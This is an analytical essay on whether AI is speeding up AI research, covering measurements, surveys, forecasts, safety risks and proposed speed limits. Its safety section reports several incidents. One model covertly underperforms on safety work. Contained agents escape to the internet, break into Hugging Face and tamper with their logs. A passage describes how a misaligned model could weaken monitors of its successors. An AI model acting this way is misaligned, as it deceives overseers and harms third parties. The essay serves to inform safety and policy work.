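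One of Anthropic's internal tests comes closer to measuring whether AI is getting better at improving AI. The company asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. But code that can be sped up that much was far from its limit to begin with, unlike the production kernel that AlphaEvolve sped up by 23%. The test also covers only one well-specified task, and people directed the development of both models.

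People still direct this work. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic was also hiring and adding chips during the period, so the acceleration was not self-sustaining even if AI caused most of it.

More measurements could distinguish a one-time speedup from a compounding one. If METR repeated its estimate every six months and found a pace of 1.9 times the old one each time, AI would have raised the speed of progress to a new, steady level. Estimates that rose from 1.9 to 2.7 to 4 would be strong evidence of compounding, provided that staff and chips had grown no faster than before. Even the steady pace would fit ten years of progress at the old rate into a little over five.

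## What researchers and forecasters expect

Showing whether AI progress keeps accelerating will take years of repeated measurements, so for now people also rely on expert judgement. Most AI surveys are about when machines will match human workers. Only a few cover whether AI would speed up its own development, and their results depend heavily on who took part and what counted as a speed-up.

### A tenfold acceleration within five years

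Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers how likely it is that one version of the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. In this version, AI does nearly all research and development, which speeds up progress in technology, including AI itself. This feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years.

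The 2016 respondents had published at one of two leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 12% thought the argument was quite likely to be correct, 17% thought it likely, 21% gave it about an even chance, 24% thought it unlikely and 26% quite unlikely. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers and asked only some of them this question. Slightly more than half of those asked gave the argument at least an even chance of being correct.

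A researcher could agree with the argument and still expect no explosion for a century, because the argument applies only once AI does nearly all research. AI has not reached that point, so METR's finding that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed doesn't test the prediction. The finding does suggest that progress can speed up noticeably while people still direct the research. The question also covers technology in general, which slow factories or clinical trials could hold back even if AI itself improved very quickly.

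### A threefold acceleration before 2029

METR (2025) asked specifically about AI progress in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting geopolitical events. They estimated the probability that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much within some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. For example, if it had grown tenfold a year over those six years, it would have to grow 1,000-fold a year to match that growth in two.

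The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When METR asked them to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. Supposing that AI beat people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench made little difference to either group's forecasts, because many participants already expected that by 2027. The experts considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

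Anthropic's doubled pace would not be enough, because the last two-year period that counts, 2027 and 2028, has to contain six years' worth of progress at the old rate. If progress were twice as fast as the old rate in 2027, it would have to be four times as fast in 2028. The comparison is rough, because METR measured Anthropic against a later period than 2018 to 2024.

The participants disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about extreme events such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, or world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when participants assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration.

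With so few participants, one or two different answers could have changed the medians noticeably, and on several questions the answers differed by orders of magnitude. METR also saw signs that some participants had understood the terms differently. Effective compute is hard to define when a new model can do things that the old one could not, so METR told participants to imagine a panel of experts judging each model's economic value.

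### Why the median date of 2050 is not a forecast of an explosion

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In June 2026 the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported that the experts' median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence was 2050. This was not a forecast of when AI would speed up AI research, or of an intelligence explosion.

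Between April 20 and May 11, the institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year that would probably happen if it did. To count as AGI, a commercial AI system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability that the panel would agree. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance that this happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

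An AI that did all of a company's research could still fail this test for years, for example because it was too expensive or did worse than good professionals in even one occupation. The panel might also be slow to agree. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier LEAP report after readers pointed out an error involving a question that likewise asked what a panel would conclude instead of what would happen.

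LEAP came closer to the subject in a survey between November 20 and December 20, 2025. Its questions were meant to investigate whether AI-driven improvements in AI could cause an explosion of capabilities, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But they asked about indirect signs, such as scores on hard programming problems, the hiring of junior staff and AI companies' value per employee. Someone could expect high programming scores because of larger training runs, without expecting runaway feedback.

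### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025 and lasting 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the other five came from nonprofits or elsewhere in industry. The interviewers asked whether the researchers expected AI to automate AI research, how that would happen and what could get in the way, and asked them to explain their reasoning.

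Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. A shortage of compute came up in 11 interviews and a shortage of data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between generating research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected generating them to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce plenty of both.

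Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automation through steady improvements, whereas academics more often expected obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. One former company researcher explained that people inside the companies had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. Sceptics replied that AI companies have a reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors. Believers are also more likely to join such companies, and academics who talk about an intelligence explosion risk looking like cranks. The two groups could therefore disagree even if they had the same evidence.

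Prominent people on both sides of this divide take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from both sides, including the academics Andrew Barto, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper does not show how likely each of them thinks an explosion is.

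In the interviews, 20 of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That 80% share may not hold for AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those interested in the subject were probably more likely to accept. They found seven participants through papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations, some of them from an AI safety training programme.

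The definitions also made agreement easier. Field and colleagues defined an intelligence explosion partly as "exponential growth in AI capabilities", but many measures of AI were already growing exponentially without a runaway feedback loop. They counted an AI as automating research if it could "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models. AlphaEvolve had arguably done this by speeding up Gemini's training before the interviews began.

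Some participants named milestones that would change their minds. One suggested a time horizon of 40 hours, which was then perhaps five doublings away, and another suggested a tenfold uplift for AI researchers. By November 2026, METR had found models with a time horizon of about a working week, and Anthropic's staff had, in informal polls, estimated a twelvefold uplift. AI has arguably passed both milestones, but people still direct the research.

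### AI 2027 and its record so far

The best-known forecast with specific dates is *AI 2027*, a story that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. It describes how AI could take over programming at a leading company and then advance to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. A forecaster can believe both if 2027 is more likely than any other single year but more than half of the total probability falls on later years.

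The AI 2027 scenario contains many numerical predictions, so people can compare it with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the scenario's final stage, from automated programming to superintelligence, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90% of the prediction, depending on which measures were included.

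Daniel Kokotajlo has moved his forecasts both later and earlier. By the end of 2025, his median date was late 2029 for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved the date to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, mainly because programming agents had improved faster than they expected.

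METR's assessment of Anthropic then led to a much larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated on November 10 that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as before, which was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This means an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

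AI progress could be behind the scenario in August and ahead of it in November because the two comparisons used different evidence. The August figure averages many measures, while the November figure covers only how much AI speeds up progress, comes from a single company, and is uncertain. At the low end of METR's range, with 80% of the increase due to AI, AI would have raised the pace to only 1.24 times its old level, and progress would not have been nearly as far ahead of expectations.

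Lifland and colleagues used several methods to predict when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, and the results ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between these results is weaker evidence than it seems because several of the methods rely on METR's assessment or Anthropic's own figures, and an error in either source would affect every prediction based on it.

### Forecasts for 2026

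Several other forecasters also expected slower progress in 2026. The table compares some of their predictions with later results.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Prediction | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's median expert | Late 2025 | Best score of 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Cotra | January 2026 | 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About a working week by November |
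| LEAP's median expert | April–May 2026 | 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed |
| The most aggressive version of the model by Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | Less than a 4% chance that AI would raise the pace of progress to 1.7 times or more by November | About 1.7 times, based on METR's assessment |

Cotra had put only a 20% chance on a horizon longer than about 40 hours, so the result was near the top of the range she considered likely. However, METR changed its set of tasks between her forecast and the result. The programming result is also less dramatic than it seems, because a score of 33% means solving five of 15 problems. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

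In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared a wider range of forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen within six months typically took six to 18 months. Their commercial interest is therefore a reason to add some time to their forecasts, but not to ignore them.

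It is too early to judge some of their boldest predictions. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research, using its own more precise definition, considered that only about 6% likely. Anthropic also has investors to persuade. In its filing for a stock market listing, Cotra reports, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

Forecasters who underestimated AI test scores may still be right about the chance of an intelligence explosion. Scores can rise faster than expected because companies spend more on training, even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. In September 2026, Naam argued that the loop is too weak.

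### Changed forecasts after November 2026

LEAP's surveys, METR's pilot and the interviews took place before the measurements of autumn 2026, so they can't show how experts in general interpret the acceleration. The forecasts published since then come from a few people who follow the subject closely and often read one another's work.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner, because it is already speeding up research more than he had expected. He is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating without more chips. Someone could therefore accept the earlier date and still doubt that the acceleration would last without more chips.

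In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%, and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year. He thinks forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already described their progress in similar terms.

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later became less comfortable with that position. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that evidence about AI research does little to show whether AI will soon surpass experts in every other field. An AI researcher can test a training method on the company's own chips, but other work may require data that AI can only collect slowly in the outside world. METR's assessment gives people who expected that to be the main obstacle no reason to change their minds.

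## What faster AI-driven progress would mean for safety

Faster AI research could be dangerous even if AI doesn't surpass experts in every field. Ord describes four ways the feedback loop could cause serious harm. AI's abilities could grow faster than people can make them safe or adapt to them. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, could corrupt its successors. Each new model could differ so much from the last that people learn little about it from earlier failures. And whoever is a few months ahead could become too powerful for anyone else to check. Some of these dangers would require something close to an intelligence explosion, but others could arise at the doubled pace METR measured at Anthropic.

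### Less time for safety research and public response

Researchers need time to find out how a model behaves, and governments need time to respond to what it can do. If AI progresses twice as fast and this work doesn't speed up, they have half as long to deal with each advance. That would be a problem even without an explosion, but an explosion would be far worse. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI did all AI research and the returns stayed at the level Ho and Whitfill estimated, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks, far less time than a legislature usually needs to pass a law.

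AI can also speed up safety research. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of them. The company could assign many of them to safety. Chan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which AI systems, working alone, found better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts had. But in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra completed less coding work when the work was framed as safety research than when it was framed as capabilities research.

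Outside AI companies, whether faster progress helps attackers or defenders more depends on the field. In cybersecurity, both sides work with software, so AI could help them at similar speed. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each recipient. A model that is good at biology is also more dangerous if it arrives before reliable safeguards against misuse.

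### Flawed models that train their successors

AI now writes much of the code for training new models and generates some of their training data. A misaligned model could use this work to pass on its goals, for instance by slipping slanted examples into the data or weakening the program that monitors the next model. People would be less likely to notice if they had handed most of the checking to AI and lost the expertise to do it themselves.

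This could happen without any acceleration if AI does enough of the work and people check too little of it. Faster progress makes it worse because a flaw can spread to more generations of models before anyone finds it. A flaw that goes unnoticed for a year affects four generations if a new one arrives every three months, and twelve if one arrives every month.

The evidence for this danger is indirect. In 2026 OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 of its agents cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The incident shows that agents can get around containment and try to hide it. It doesn't show that agents have tried to influence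 how a company trains its next model.

Anthropic judged in August that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed on balance, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. The reviewers, who work at METR, describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. If the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, faster progress will remove that protection sooner.

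### Larger jumps and fewer useful warnings

A minor failure can reveal a problem before a more capable model causes serious harm in the same way. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards, contributed to some recent incidents. The company has thousands of these environments, so finding and repairing the bad ones takes time. Lessons from a failure are most useful if the next model resembles the one that failed.

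If AI progress doubled in speed, a company that kept its release schedule would make each new model twice as large a jump over the last. It could keep the jumps the same size by releasing models twice as often, but then it would have half as long to study each one. Either way, it could still learn from each release, but less well than before. At ten times the old pace, a company that released a model every three months would fit what used to be two and a half years of progress into each release.

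Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. This safety argument depends partly on new models resembling earlier ones, but the report acknowledges that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Mythos Preview scored far above Anthropic's earlier trend, so large jumps can happen even without an intelligence explosion.

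### When a few months' lead becomes decisive

Suppose a rival always reaches the leader's level three months later. If progress doubles in speed, that delay equals six months of progress at the old pace. If progress is ten times as fast, it equals two and a half years. The gap between what the two can do therefore grows as progress speeds up, even though the delay stays the same.

Faster AI-driven progress might let a country turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberattacks. Within a country, a company or part of the government with secret access to the best models might use them to influence officials. Automating the work of the state could also let someone seize power with the cooperation of fewer people.

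Six months of progress is unlikely to give anyone that much power, so a decisive lead probably requires much more than a doubling. Powerful advances also rarely stay secret, as Hanson points out. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that, as of May 2026, open models trailed the best closed ones by only four months. But companies can keep their strongest models to themselves, so their real lead may be longer. A rival who fears a decisive lead might also attack before anyone has one.

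### Company thresholds for automated research

AI companies have set thresholds for how far AI can automate or speed up AI research before they consider the risk much higher. According to Cotra's summary of Anthropic's July 2026 policy, the company's threshold has two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that the cause is plausibly AI's automation of research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

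OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set a more distant threshold than Anthropic's. Its highest level for self-improvement requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. A company could be well past Anthropic's threshold and still far from OpenAI's.

Anthropic's threshold covers acceleration even when people still do part of the research. METR (2026) criticised the company's February risk report for overlooking that possibility and for inadequately supporting its conclusion about the risk from automated research. In August, Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because its best task-based tests had become too easy, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary.

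METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic has since told investors that it may soon meet the main threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, based on her reading of the policy and METR's findings.

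Measurement can't settle whether the pace has doubled because METR's range includes values on both sides of a doubling. Brinsa reports that Anthropic had publicly put the speed-up at less than two, and that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative. The wording of the policy helps a little, since Anthropic needs only to expect a doubling and find AI a plausible cause. Even so, a company that judges its own progress has a lot of discretion near the threshold.

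### Visibility, constraints and preparation

In the September 2026 paper from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, Chan and colleagues recommend that governments prioritise getting a clearer view of automated AI research, developing ways to steer and constrain an explosion, and preparing society for its effects.

To track AI-driven progress, governments could require companies to report how much research AI does, how fast their models improve, and how they divide spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. The spending figures would help settle whether AI or extra experiment compute caused the acceleration at Anthropic. Auditors could also work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at US nuclear plants. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three public measures, covering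 AI's share of research, oversight of AI agents and use of compute. Voluntary publication is a start, but METR's assessment shows how much a company may still withhold.

Governments could try to constrain an explosion by allowing further development only if safeguards such as reliable monitoring are in place. They could also require companies to run some automated research on networks with no outside connection, which might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. Data centres could prepare to pause particular research jobs in an emergency.

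Preparation includes emergency plans for mass job losses, international conflict and loss of control over AI. Chan and colleagues also want governments to fund medical defences against AI-enabled biological attacks and ensure that citizens have AI tools that can expose unlawful uses of AI by the state. Much of this would be worthwhile even if the pace of progress never more than doubled. Strict constraints also delay useful technology, so they are harder to justify without evidence of an explosion, and better reporting is a sensible place to start.

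### Proposals for a speed limit

According to DW11 (2026), in *DW11's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed principles for legislation that include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

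When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss data, he suggested that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI's behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published the company's losses in return, but argued that pretraining loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

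The main weakness of a limit on loss is that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index of general ability and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore stop GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

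Companies would respond by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. They could also change the training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another of Anthropic's objections, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Progress might then jump as soon as they were allowed to continue.

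Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Tracking these would make a limit harder to avoid, but companies would still have a reason to favour whatever these measures don't capture. A limit on the overall pace of progress would cover more methods, but it would be hard to enforce while estimates of that pace are so uncertain.

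Competition is another obstacle to slowing down. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company indicated in its filing for a stock market listing that it would not slow down alone and that it expected to lose to rivals if it failed to automate the improvement of its models. A common limit could remove that pressure only if companies and countries could verify that everyone was complying. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse the power to impose limits by slowing every company except one it favoured.

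### Benefits and delays outside the laboratory

Slowing AI down would delay its benefits, and people who are ill now could die waiting for a cure that faster research would have found in time. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and other technologies forward by years or decades, possibly including large-scale manufacturing that assembles materials atom by atom. AI could also help find treatments for diseases that drug companies neglect.

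However, even if an intelligence explosion happened inside an AI company, the rest of the world might change much more slowly. New technologies depend on experiments, specialised materials and regulatory approval. If AI designed a promising drug in a day, doctors would still have to test it on patients and wait for the results. AI could also become superhuman in mathematics or cybersecurity long before it did in other fields, which would give people more time to adapt.

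These delays are a good reason not to expect the whole economy to speed up as quickly as AI research, but they protect us much less from harm that AI can do through software. A cyberattack doesn't require a new factory, and a model could corrupt its successor inside the company's data centre. Delays can also slow our response to a harm, as when a vaccine takes longer to distribute than the virus takes to spread.

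It is also unclear what people would do with the extra time. Chan and colleagues point out that legal and physical safeguards can take years to establish, so governments that wait for the effects to become obvious may start too late.
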